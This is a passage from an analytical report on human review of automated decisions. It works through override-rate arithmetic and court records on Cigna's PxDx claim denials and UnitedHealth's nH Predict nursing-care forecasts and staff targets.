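As a share of all cases, the reviewer fixes *es* and spoils (1 − *e*)*f*. Adding the two gives the override rate:

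override rate = *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

The error rate after review starts from the software's own error rate, takes away the errors that the reviewer fixes and adds the ones that he creates:

error rate after review = *e* − *es* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Errors therefore fall only if *es* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, which means that more than half of the overrides have to be correct.

A hypothetical reviewer checks 1,000 decisions and overrides 50% of the software's errors and 2% of its correct decisions. If the software is wrong 10% of the time, it makes 100 errors. The reviewer fixes 50 of them but wrongly overrides 18 of the 900 correct decisions, which leaves 68 errors. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, it makes 20 errors. The same reviewer fixes 10 but wrongly overrides about 20 of the 980 correct decisions, so the number of errors rises to about 30.

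This reviewer is equally skilled in both cases, but in the second there are fewer errors to catch and more correct decisions to wrongly overturn. His selectivity, meaning how much likelier he is to override a wrong recommendation than a right one, is 50 / 2, or 25. His overrides reduce errors only if his selectivity exceeds (1 − *e*) / *e*, where *e* is the software's error rate. That threshold is 9 when the software is wrong 10% of the time and 49 when it is wrong 2% of the time. At an error rate of about 3.8%, his overrides fix as many errors as they introduce.

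Allegheny County staff overrode 43% of mistaken flags and 34% of all flags, which suggests a selectivity of only about 1.3. But this isn't a fair test of the formula, because staff weren't supposed to follow every correct score. They might have had a good reason not to investigate a correctly flagged call, such as a recent investigation of the same family.

The table compares some hypothetical reviewers, each with 1,000 cases.

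| Reviewer | *e* | *s* | *f* | Overrides | Errors before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files; mediocre software | 10% | 50% | 2% | 68 | 100 | 68 |
| Reads the files; good software | 2% | 50% | 2% | about 30 | 20 | about 30 |
| Overrides at random; mediocre software | 10% | 6.8% | 6.8% | 68 | 100 | about 154 |
| Signs everything; mediocre software | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 100 | 100 |
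| Reads very carefully; excellent software | 0.5% | 80% | 0% | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The first and third reviewers have the same override rate, but one removes about a third of the errors and the other increases them by more than half. The last reviewer catches most of the errors even though she overrides only 4 cases in 1,000, a rate that looks much like rubber-stamping.

*s* and *f* also depend on how willing the reviewer is to disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate two traits, a person's ability to tell good advice from bad and their general readiness to accept advice. A reviewer who becomes more willing to override catches more errors but overturns more correct decisions. When the software is more accurate than the person, a greater readiness to accept its advice improves the results.

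Suppose the reviewer with the good software starts to override only when he is surer, and *f* falls from 2% to 0.5%. In the standard version of the theory, *s* falls to about 30%. He now fixes 6 errors and overturns about 5 correct decisions, so review reduces errors from 20 to about 19. He is no better at telling errors from correct decisions, but he gets better results by overriding less. If a regulator pressed him to override more, his results would get worse.

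### When one kind of error costs more

The calculation so far treats every error as equally bad, but a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval may have different costs, *D* and *A*. If the reviewer sees only recommended denials, each correct override prevents a wrongful denial, and each mistaken one produces a wrongful approval. Leaving aside the reviewer's salary, review is then worthwhile only if *esD* is greater than (1 − *e*)*fA*.

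With the invented loan figures and software that is wrong 10% of the time, the reviewer approves 50 good applicants the software had rejected, along with 18 who will default. The bank gains $25,000 from the good loans (50 × $500) and loses $90,000 on the defaults (18 × $5,000). Review has cut the number of errors by a third but left the bank $65,000 worse off. The bank therefore has a reason to discourage such overrides, even though they benefit the 50 good applicants who would otherwise have been refused.

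The result can go the other way in health insurance. With software that is wrong 2% of the time, the reviewer fixes 10 wrongful denials and approves about 20 unnecessary treatments. The number of errors goes up, but review is still worthwhile if a wrongful denial does more than about twice as much harm as an unnecessary treatment. It surely does for a patient who needs cancer treatment. But the insurer pays for the unnecessary treatment and may bear little of the harm from a wrongful denial. So a company and its customers can agree on every number in the formula and still disagree about whether the reviewer is doing a good job.

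### Evidence that would show real judgment

An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. According to the European Union report, this may reflect trust in the tool, but it also raises doubts about whether the officers judged cases independently. The figure alone can't show whether they did. A firm could also raise its override rate by setting its reviewers a quota, without anyone reading the files more carefully.

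Accuracy figures leave a gap too. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) points out that neither accuracy nor agreement with the software reveals whether the system has changed how much evidence a person demands before making a decision. Better evidence would include:

- Independent decisions on a random sample of cases, by qualified people who see neither the recommendation nor the reviewer's decision. Comparing these decisions with the originals gives estimates of *e*, *s* and *f*.
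- Results from planted errors. Some airports insert fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and tell the screener at once whether they caught them. A bank could do something similar with altered loan files.
- The reviewer's own decision, recorded before the recommendation appears. This shows how often the software changes the reviewer's mind, and in which direction.
- Logs of which documents the reviewer opened and for how long.
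- Later outcomes, such as repayments on approved loans and successful appeals.
- What happened to reviewers who wrongly overrode the software, compared with those who wrongly agreed with it.

The random sample has to be large. If the software is wrong 2% of the time, 1,000 cases contain only about 20 errors. A reviewer who catches 10 of them might have a true catch rate between about 30% and 70%. Planted errors avoid this shortage, but the bank has to make them as subtle as real ones, which is hard when it doesn't know which real errors its reviewers have missed.

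## Court records on review time: Cigna's PxDx

Companies seldom publish how long their reviewers spend on each case. The best-known figure, an average of 1.2 seconds, comes from internal documents at Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers. It refers to the time Cigna's medical directors took to sign each denial from a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". Patients have since sued over the system in California and Connecticut. Cigna disputes the figure, and the California court has not yet had to decide whether it is accurate.

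### How PxDx works

PxDx compares the procedure and diagnosis codes on a claim with a list of the diagnoses Cigna accepts as a reason to pay for certain tests and treatments. If the codes match, the software can approve the claim automatically. Otherwise, it flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director. According to a March 2023 ProPublica article, reported with The Capitol Forum, the medical directors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. The article relied on company documents and interviews with former employees, several of whom spoke anonymously.

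One of the patients was Nick van Terheyden, a physician. His doctor suspected that a lack of vitamin D was causing the pain in his bones, and a blood test confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". When van Terheyden appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial on the grounds that his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though a deficiency is hard to document without a test. He then went to an outside reviewer, who read his medical record and found the test justified. Cigna paid the bill more than seven months after the test.

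Alan Muney, a former pediatrician who helped create the list at Cigna, explained the economics to ProPublica. Normally a nurse screens a claim and a medical director reviews it before the insurer refuses to pay on medical grounds. Former executives said that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so paying the bill for a cheap test made more sense.

PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014, Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. Until then it had paid every claim for this test without review. A company presentation estimated that the change would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial, and Cigna added the test. A full review would have cost a few hundred dollars, so these denials made financial sense only if nobody did one.

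If a regulator had forced Cigna's doctors to read every file, the company might well have resumed paying for the nerve test, even if the doctors would have agreed with every denial. This fits Crootof and colleagues' point that human slowness can be useful, because a review requirement can protect patients by making denials expensive, whether or not the reviewers have good judgment.

### Where the 1.2 seconds come from

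ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The patients' *Third Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) repeats the 1.2-second figure, citing the article, and the judge's later order repeats it, citing the complaint. All three therefore rely on the documents that the reporters saw.

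At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. One doctor could do that in two and a half working weeks, and Cigna had several doctors and two months. At five minutes per file, the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for about 70 doctors. Muney told ProPublica that manual review would have meant hiring many more medical directors.

The reporters also saw a spreadsheet listing how many PxDx cases each medical director had handled. Former Cigna doctors said these were all denials. One medical director handled 121,000 in January and February 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. Even a doctor who did nothing else for eight hours a day would have had less than ten seconds for each. This calculation uses only the counts, so it holds even if the 1.2-second average is wrong. Cigna did not respond to ProPublica's detailed questions about the numbers.

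The article doesn't explain how the review times in the documents were measured. A former Cigna doctor described clicking through 50 cases in 10 seconds, or 0.2 seconds a case, which is one-sixth of the average. The average may be higher because other batches took longer or because the measured time included gaps between batches.

An average also can't show how long a doctor spent on any one claim. Suppose a medical director signs a batch of 50 denials in a minute, an average of 1.2 seconds each. The doctor may have glanced down the list and clicked. Or perhaps one claim looked odd and took 50 seconds, and the other 49 went through unread. If all 50 claims were for the same test and diagnosis, the doctor may even have spent the minute judging whether Cigna's rule made sense, then applied it to every claim without considering the individual patients.

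But the average does limit how many claims can have received a proper review. If the figure is right and a proper review takes at least two minutes, the doctors could have given one to at most 3,000 of the 300,000 claims, or 1%, in those 100 hours, even if they spent no time on the rest. If 30 seconds is enough, the limit is 12,000 claims, or 4%. An individual patient still can't prove from the average that nobody read her file.

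Review time is weak evidence of whether the denials were correct. If Cigna's list was right about nearly every claim, a doctor could sign with almost no review and make few mistakes. But the speed suggests that the doctors would have missed nearly all of the errors that only a patient's file could reveal. ProPublica's article doesn't include how often medical directors refused to sign, which would be useful to know.

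### Cigna's account

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied to ProPublica that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. It later gave a fuller explanation in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides summarised their positions.

Cigna says PxDx is meant to speed up the approval of covered, medically necessary services. It also identifies claims whose diagnosis codes do not meet the company's coverage policies. A medical director then looks at the procedure, diagnosis code, relevant policy and other basic claim information, and approves the denial if he or she agrees that the service was unnecessary. Cigna therefore maintains that doctors make the decisions. It says that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate and wouldn't support the patients' case anyway. It argues that its doctors can work efficiently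 because they rely on policies that already reflect the medical research.

Cigna also stresses that PxDx covers only some claims. In a sworn statement included with an earlier request to dismiss the lawsuit (Cigna, 2024), Julie Kessel, one of its medical officers, said that Cigna applies PxDx only after the patient has received the service, so on this account it never stops anyone from getting care. The patient and the provider then get a letter that names the service, the diagnosis code that Cigna did not accept and the policy behind the denial. Patients can appeal, and Cigna says its medical directors would reverse a denial if they received information showing that the service was necessary. It adds that in-network providers mostly should not have billed patients for the denied amount, because their contracts with Cigna generally forbid this.

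This account is more convincing for some services than for others. PxDx could speed up payment for a service that used to need manual review. It can't have done so for the nerve test, because Cigna was already paying all those claims without looking at them. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who was not involved in developing PxDx, told ProPublica that it was "a system built to deny claims".

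The denials also come after treatment, and a patient with an unpaid bill is usually better off than one who never got the scan. But some treatments come in a series. Randall Rentsch, one of the plaintiffs, says that Cigna refused to pay for the first of several spinal injections for a pinched nerve. He kept going because he was in severe pain, but the charges for the first two rounds came to $5,014.80, which might have led someone with less money to stop.

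Cigna and its critics disagree less than one might expect about the facts of who decides a claim. Cigna says the medical director works from the codes, the policy and some basic information, and does not say that the doctor reads the patient's medical record. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information such as the patient's race and gender. The software has already compared the codes with the policy, so the doctor is in much the same position as an underwriter whose screen shows only the data that went into the score. Such a reviewer might notice that the software had misapplied the policy but would have trouble noticing that a patient was an exception to it.

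A better argument for Cigna is that it made the medical judgment earlier, when it wrote the coverage policies. If a test is useless for everyone with a certain diagnosis, a doctor gains nothing by reading each patient's history. The argument is weaker if the value of the test depends on the patient's symptoms, as it did for van Terheyden.

Appeals can't correct many wrong PxDx denials if only 5% of patients file them, as one Cigna document estimated. The denied services typically cost a few hundred dollars, which many people will pay to avoid the trouble of appealing.

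### The order of 31 March 2025

The California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, began in July 2023 in the federal court in Sacramento. By 2024 it had six named plaintiffs, all covered by employer health plans. These plans generally fall under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), a federal law that requires the people who run a plan to follow its terms and act in its members' interests.

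The plaintiffs claimed that Cigna owed them benefits and that it had breached its duties under ERISA by letting an algorithm make decisions that the plans reserved for a medical director. They also claimed that it had broken California's unfair competition law by violating the state's rule that only a licensed clinician may deny care as medically unnecessary. Cigna asked the judge to dismiss all three claims.

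In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Dale Drozd of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California rejected part of that request. At this stage, a judge generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether they would amount to a violation of the law. Drozd therefore did not find that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim. Courthouse News also notes in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) that such a ruling doesn't decide the merits.

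The parties mainly disagreed about what it means for a doctor to make a decision. According to the complaint, Cigna promised in its policies that "a Medical Director" would determine medical necessity. Cigna replied that the complaint itself described doctors using the algorithm to deny claims, so a medical director had made each determination. Courts often defer to the company that runs a plan when it interprets the plan's wording. Judge Drozd assumed that Cigna was entitled to this deference but still rejected its interpretation. In his view, the plan's plain language did not let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

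Drozd applied the same reasoning to the California rule. On the facts alleged, the algorithm, not the clinicians, had denied the claims. He added that the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm if they spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request. He didn't specify in the order how much time would be enough. The plaintiffs would have had a harder argument if the average had been a minute, and they might have had no argument about time if nobody had leaked the documents.

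The lawsuit names two Cigna companies as defendants, so the doctors are not a liability sink here. Cigna used the doctors' involvement mainly as a defence, arguing that it had kept its promise because a doctor had signed. If the ruling's reasoning holds at trial, an insurer can't satisfy such a promise with a signature alone.

Cigna also argued that ERISA overrode the state claim. Drozd disagreed, because ERISA does not override state laws that regulate insurance, and the California rule regulates insurance by barring insurers from selling cheaper policies under which someone other than a clinician decides medical necessity. He also thought that requiring a clinician would make insurers likely to pay more claims. The only support for this was the plaintiffs' allegation that PxDx let Cigna deny claims it had previously paid. The nerve-test estimate is consistent with his view, but the cost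 of review could explain it just as well as the doctors' judgment could.

### What the judge dismissed

Cigna won on several other points, and Judge Drozd considered evidence on one of them. Kessel said that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that Cigna had no letters of this kind for three of the six plaintiffs: Suzanne Kisting-Leung, Cristina Thornhill and Amanda Bredlow. The plaintiffs said that Cigna routinely concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence of this. Drozd therefore found that the three women's claims had not gone through PxDx and that the women could not sue over it.

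The case is named after Kisting-Leung, but PxDx did not deny her claims. Cigna said it refused to pay for her ultrasounds because her plan did not cover them. It closed Thornhill's claim after asking for medical records and not receiving them, and it told Bredlow that a procedure code was missing or invalid. All three wrongly believed that PxDx had denied their claims. They made this mistake even with lawyers, so an ordinary patient has little chance of working out how an insurer reached its decision.

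Rentsch's 2016 denial letter mentioned PxDx, but he says he learned about the practice only from ProPublica's 2023 article. The judge dismissed his benefits claim and his state claim as too late, relying on the letter for both. His other ERISA claim survived because its deadline depended on what he actually knew, and receiving the letter did not prove that he had understood it.

Drozd also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits because none of them had identified the plan terms that entitled them to the disputed service. Kisting-Leung had quoted a Cigna coverage policy that called the ultrasound medically necessary for patients like her, but the judge held that this policy was not the plan itself. He allowed the plaintiffs to amend their complaint.

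They decided not to, so the remaining claims are about how Cigna made its decisions. The plaintiffs could win without proving that a careful doctor would have approved any of the treatments. If they win, the judge could order Cigna to change its process, which might help future patients. But the case may end without anyone establishing how often PxDx was wrong.

### Class certification and the Connecticut case

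After the order, three plaintiffs still had claims over PxDx: Rentsch, Samantha Dababneh and Abdulhussein Abbas. Cigna refused to cover Dababneh's vitamin D test in a letter that she says carried the name "Cigna Healthcare" and no doctor's signature. Abbas says Cigna used PxDx to refuse $36,565 in charges for monitoring during back surgery, far more than the few hundred dollars that former employees described as typical. By August 2026, the court papers listed only Dababneh and Rentsch as plaintiffs.

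The plaintiffs want to represent everyone in an ERISA plan run by Cigna who lost benefits through PxDx, as well as a separate group in California. They need the judge to certify a class, which depends largely on whether the members' claims have enough in common to be tried together. Cigna says they don't, because each service has its own coverage policy, some patients appealed and others did not, and some never received a bill. Its argument that every claim is different is somewhat at odds with its defense of a system that sorts claims by their codes. The plaintiffs answer that the members have in common that Cigna put all their claims through the same process, without individual review.

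On 24 August, the two sides asked the judge to approve the timetable in their *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The plaintiffs' brief on class certification would be due on 29 October 2026, Cigna's opposition on 11 January 2027 and the plaintiffs' reply on 15 March. An earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027.

A second proposed class action, *Snyder v. The Cigna Group*, is pending in Connecticut and makes similar allegations about PxDx under ERISA and state unfair competition law. Lawyers there began gathering evidence in March 2024, more than a year before the California plaintiffs did. The two cases now use the same search terms and the same employees' files, and Cigna's witnesses testify only once for both.

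By August 2026, Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents in the California case. Lawyers had questioned at least eight of its witnesses and planned to question its remaining corporate representative in mid-October. If these records include the PxDx logs, they could show what a medical director saw on screen, how long each batch took and how often a doctor refused to sign.

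## Court records on staff targets: UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Former employees say that managers at UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, judged front-line reviewers of nursing-home care by how closely a patient's stay matched a computer forecast. These reviewers follow a patient for days or weeks, talk to the family and collect the medical notes, whereas Cigna's doctors allegedly spent about a second on each claim. A reviewer judged this way can examine a case properly, conclude that the forecast is wrong and still have a reason to go along with it.

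### What nH Predict estimates

The forecast comes from nH Predict, a program owned by naviHealth, which manages care after a hospital stay for several Medicare Advantage insurers. UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 and renamed it Home & Community Care in 2024, as the trade publication Becker's reports in *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. Much of what the public knows about the program comes from four 2023 articles by Casey Ross and Bob Herman in the medical news outlet STAT. The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces them.

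Suppose a man breaks his shoulder and moves from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, a nursing home that provides daily nursing or therapy. A naviHealth care coordinator, usually a nurse or therapist, enters his diagnosis, age and living situation into nH Predict and answers questions such as how much help he needs to reach the toilet. The program compares him with similar patients in a database of six million and estimates how far he will recover, how much therapy he will need and how long he will stay. For one such man, who was in his 80s and had heart failure and kidney disease, it estimated a stay of 17 days.

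The estimated length of stay reflects an average, so some patients will need longer. Past stays also depended on more than patients' health. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies algorithmic bias, told STAT that some people leave early because they can't pay, and that the forecasts reproduce such inequalities. naviHealth has published no study of the forecasts' accuracy.

Doctors and nursing homes may not choose the right length of stay either. Tom Scully, who founded naviHealth, said that many patients used to spend 20 days in a nursing home simply because Medicare's rules allowed it. Several former employees thought nH Predict was useful and objected only to how managers applied it.

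### The targets

According to internal documents that STAT obtained, naviHealth's 2022 target for care coordinators was to keep stays within 3% of the forecast days. For 2023 it tightened this to less than 1%. The target applied to patients as a group, so if the program allotted ten patients 100 days in total, they could stay 101.

A coordinator could therefore let one patient stay longer if others left sooner. One coordinator had 27 patients when STAT visited. If each had a forecast of 17 days, the 2022 target would allow almost 14 extra days across the whole group, and the 2023 target fewer than 5. One patient who caught pneumonia and needed another week would alone exceed the 2023 allowance.

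The 2023 target also counted "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document didn't mention them. If naviHealth had left them out before, counting them gave coordinators some slack, so the target may have tightened less than the percentages suggest. Oddly, counting them also meant that a patient forecast to stay 17 days who went back to hospital after 3 would free up 14 days for everyone else.

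A spokesperson told STAT that the 1% figure relied on company-wide data, and that naviHealth used several measures of performance and didn't judge anyone by this one in isolation. The target is achievable across the whole company if the forecasts are right on average, because long and short stays cancel out, but in a group of 27 patients they often won't. Suppose that actual stays vary around a correct average forecast of 17 days with a standard deviation of 8 days (an invented figure). The average stay for 27 patients then has a standard deviation of about 1.5 days, while the 1% margin is only 0.17 days. A coordinator would miss the target by chance with about 46% of such groups. One who met it month after month would probably be doing something to make stays match the forecasts.

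Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in the spring of 2023 for failing to meet performance goals, including the one for length of stay, and for filing paperwork late. Her case therefore doesn't show the effect of the target alone. She also remembered a 78-year-old man who couldn't manage the stairs at home after knee surgery. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to go up and down them on his bottom. Even Lynch thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for him, so a harsh denial may still be correct under those rules.

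In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, a reviewer fears departing from a recommendation and being wrong. UnitedHealth's target is cruder. An extra day counts against the coordinator even if the patient obviously needed it, so better information about the patient does not protect the coordinator.

The evidence for the targets is fairly strong, because STAT saw them in writing and the company discussed the 1% figure without denying it existed. The evidence for how managers enforced them is weaker, since it rests largely on accounts from three former employees, two of them anonymous. UnitedHealth said it was false that naviHealth gives employees incentives to use a tool to deny care.

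### UnitedHealth's sworn account

UnitedHealth gave a fuller answer in February 2026, when patients suing the company asked the court to make it hand over more documents. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) came with sworn statements from several people, including Allysia Druga, a naviHealth vice president. She says that about 1,500 care coordinators review continuing stays and about 460 other clinicians handle prior authorization. Both groups may approve care but not deny it. If they can't establish that care is medically necessary, they refer the case to a medical director.

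Andrea Vogler, who oversees the medical directors' training, says naviHealth has the equivalent of about 122 full-time medical directors. They train for eight to twelve weeks and review each patient's clinical information against Medicare's criteria. Druga says naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict or its reports to deny care.

UnitedHealth's lawyers go a little further in their brief, writing that the doctors decide "without relying on nH Predict". The paragraph they cite from Druga's statement doesn't contain those words. Druga also says that from 2019 until May 2023, staff ran an nH Predict report when they referred a prior authorization request for nursing care to a medical director. She doesn't say whether the doctor read it, but it is hard to see why else staff would have run one then.

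At least one naviHealth medical director did cite the program's forecast when asserting that a patient had recovered enough to lose coverage, according to records that STAT obtained. In 2019, the program estimated that Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder, would need 16.6 days of care. Her insurer stopped paying on the 17th day, though she couldn't dress herself or push a walker without help. A federal judge later called the decision "at best, speculative". Walter's insurer was Security Health Plan, and UnitedHealth didn't yet own naviHealth, so her case doesn't disprove Druga's account of UnitedHealth's own plans.

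UnitedHealth's account and STAT's conflict less than they seem to. UnitedHealth describes who issues denials, while the targets applied to the coordinators, who decide whether to approve more days or send the case to a doctor. UnitedHealth's lawyers argue that the coordinators' performance measures are irrelevant because coordinators can't deny coverage. But a target can discourage coordinators from approving more days, and a patient loses coverage only after a coordinator stops approving it.

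The doctors could still correct this by approving the cases that coordinators should have approved, but there are some signs that they didn't always do so. In 2021, naviHealth staff complained that doctors had ended coverage for patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one doctor "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager told STAT that the company didn't know of these complaints and trained its doctors to read every document.

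Until November 2023, naviHealth also barred front-line staff from approving rehabilitation for most permanent nursing home residents. Staff had to send these requests to a doctor, who almost always refused them, according to one current and one former employee. naviHealth disputed this and said the cases were complex enough to need a doctor. It also said it didn't know its denial rates, which makes its objection hard to check.

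When families shouted at Lynch, she told them that she was only a messenger and that a doctor would make the final decision. UnitedHealth now also argues in court that doctors make the final decisions. This places the responsibility on a small group of doctors, about one for every 12 coordinators on continuing stays, who work from records the coordinators assembled.

### Why the date of a review could matter

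Druga says that nH Predict also helps set the dates on which a coordinator collects a patient's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a doctor. The coordinator has the final say on the schedule, and UnitedHealth points out that Medicare requires periodic assessments. But STAT reported that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact date nH Predict forecast.

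This timing could change the outcome even if no doctor ever saw the forecast, though that is an inference the filing does not establish. One reason is that naviHealth can end coverage only after a review. If a patient is ready to leave on day 17 and the review is on day 20, the plan pays for three unnecessary days, so reviewing on the forecast date makes sense. But if the patient isn't ready, every review is another chance for a mistake. If doctors wrongly ended coverage in 10% of such reviews, independently each time, the patient's risk of wrongly losing coverage would be 10% with one review and 34% with four.

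A former coordinator told STAT that a supervisor had instructed her to request new records immediately for patients who won appeals, so that naviHealth could begin another review. Gary Bent's wife said she overturned two denials in the summer of 2022 while he was recovering from brain surgery, but lost her challenge to a third, which came a few days later. He went home with a fever and returned to hospital the next day with bacterial meningitis. naviHealth said that repeated denials can have good reasons, for example when a wheelchair ramp the patient was waiting for has been installed.

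The date may also affect what the doctor looks for. One training document told coordinators to discuss the forecast discharge date on their first visit and to talk to the patient again a day or two before a denial. Another suggested a reply to nursing homes that thought it unsafe for a patient to leave: "Why would this patient be any different?" By the time the file reaches a doctor, everyone has been preparing for a particular day, and whoever wants a longer stay has to justify it. Early planning does give the coordinator time to arrange home care and equipment, and a doctor who read the whole file with an open mind would undo much of the date's effect.

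### *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*

Relatives of two dead patients sued UnitedHealth in the federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. The case, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, now has eight named plaintiffs. Its best-known allegation is that nH Predict has a 90% error rate, a figure inferred from appeals. Potter (2026) observed in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New* that the allegation was still circulating as breaking news in September 2026.

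*Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026) says that UnitedHealth stopped paying for most of the plaintiffs' care after about 8 to 19 days, and alleges that it disciplined or fired employees who departed from the forecast. The motion also cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits, since naviHealth began working for UnitedHealth's plans in July 2019. But we can't assume that nH Predict explains the whole rise, because this care includes rehabilitation hospitals, where UnitedHealth says it doesn't use the program, and the Senate report discusses several other software tools.

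On 13 February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because the federal Medicare Act overrides them. He kept two, for breach of contract and breach of the duty to carry out a contract in good faith. These claims depend only on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The court will therefore examine who made the decisions, without reviewing whether a patient needed another week of care.

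That question is harder to answer here than in the Cigna case, where the judge rejected the idea that a doctor can decide by pushing a button. A naviHealth doctor might have spent half an hour on a file that reached him on the forecast date because a coordinator had a target to meet. The coordinator is also clinical staff. UnitedHealth could arguably have kept its promise as literally worded while the target determined many of the results. Tunheim has not yet ruled on whether that would be a breach.

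In August 2025, UnitedHealth asked to split discovery, the stage at which the two sides exchange evidence. The first part would have covered only whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the named plaintiffs' cases, and UnitedHealth would then have asked for judgment before anyone examined the wider group. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2025), by Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins, denied the request because the split would save time only if UnitedHealth won the first part, and because much of the evidence was relevant to both parts. The refusal matters because eight patients' files could hardly reveal a tendency to defer to the forecast.

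### What the documents could show

UnitedHealth still withheld many documents, and the plaintiffs went back to court. The same court's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by Elkins on 9 March, granted most of their requests at least in part. The table's second column is an inference about what each kind of document might reveal.

| What UnitedHealth must produce | What it could show |
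|---|---|
| Policies and training materials since 2017 | What managers told staff to do with the forecast, and what changed in 2019 |
| Documents about nH Predict's design, purpose and use | Whether UnitedHealth or naviHealth meant it to replace doctors' decisions |
| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors since November 2017 | Whether the doctors had targets too, and what happened to people who missed them |
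| Documents on the purchase of naviHealth and the expected savings | Whether UnitedHealth counted on shorter stays in advance |
| Records of its internal AI Review Board | Whether anyone checked how reviewers used the forecasts |
| Names of staff involved in denials for 300 potential class members | Witnesses who can say whether they saw the forecast |

Elkins did not require UnitedHealth to hand over the program's source code, data and rules. This matters little for assessing whether people exercised their own judgment, which depends much more on what they did with the forecast than on how the program calculated it.

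The discipline records may not help the plaintiffs much. Julie Karger, a personnel director at UnitedHealth, says in her sworn statement that the files leave out managers' notes and usually record a dismissal only as a short code, such as "voluntary" or "involuntary". Such a file wouldn't show whether an employee was dismissed for exceeding the forecast.

The table also has no direct count of how often doctors departed from the forecast. The best evidence would be patient files that contain the forecast date, the coordinator's recommendation, the doctor's decision and the last day of coverage. UnitedHealth has produced the named plaintiffs' files, which run to more than 18,000 pages. It also offered records for a random sample of potential class members and says the plaintiffs never replied. But the class includes only people who lost benefits, so the sample would miss many overrides, because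 it would exclude patients for whom a doctor approved a longer stay that nobody later denied. A fair count needs every case that coordinators referred to a doctor, including the approvals.

With those records, an expert could check whether coverage ended on the exact forecast date far more often than a day or two either side. Recovery times vary, so even an accurate forecast shouldn't produce a sharp spike on that date. The expert could also compare prior authorization decisions for similar patients before and after May 2023, when staff stopped running the reports. If doctors approved more requests afterward, the reports had probably influenced them. The comparison would have to stop at November 2023, when naviHealth relaxed its other restrictions.

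The law firm ArentFox Schiff notes in *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit* that the discovery materials will stay private, so the public may see only what the parties quote in open filings. The court moved the deadline for handing over the materials from 30 March to 29 April, as Hilton reported in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, and then allowed another short delay in its *Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026).

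### The timetable and the new defence

The court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), issued on 21 May, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for class certification. The exchange of factual evidence ends on 11 March 2027, and the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. These dates may have moved, because at a hearing on 1 September Elkins gave the plaintiffs an extra month to name their experts and told both sides to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026).

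At the same hearing, she let UnitedHealth add a defence called the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing over a price that a regulator has approved. The defence responds to the plaintiffs' theory of damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) argues that members overpaid for their plans because they didn't get the human review they had been promised. On this theory, the plaintiffs can win without proving that any particular denial was wrong. But UnitedHealth may now be able to defeat it with the filed-rate defence, and then the court might never decide how much the doctors relied on the forecast.

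### The suit against Humana

Humana, another large Medicare Advantage insurer, hired naviHealth to manage its members' care and faces a similar proposed class action, *Barrows v. Humana*. The family of one patient, Susan Hagood, says Humana stopped paying for her nursing care after two weeks, while she was still incapacitated. An administrative law judge upheld that denial. Humana says only physician medical directors issue its denials. Because UnitedHealth owns naviHealth, the plaintiffs may need UnitedHealth's records to show that the staff who handled Humana's patients had targets. The court's *Scheduling Order* (2025) sets 22 December 2026 as the deadline for the plaintiffs' final brief on class certification.

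## Appeal statistics: what reversed denials reveal

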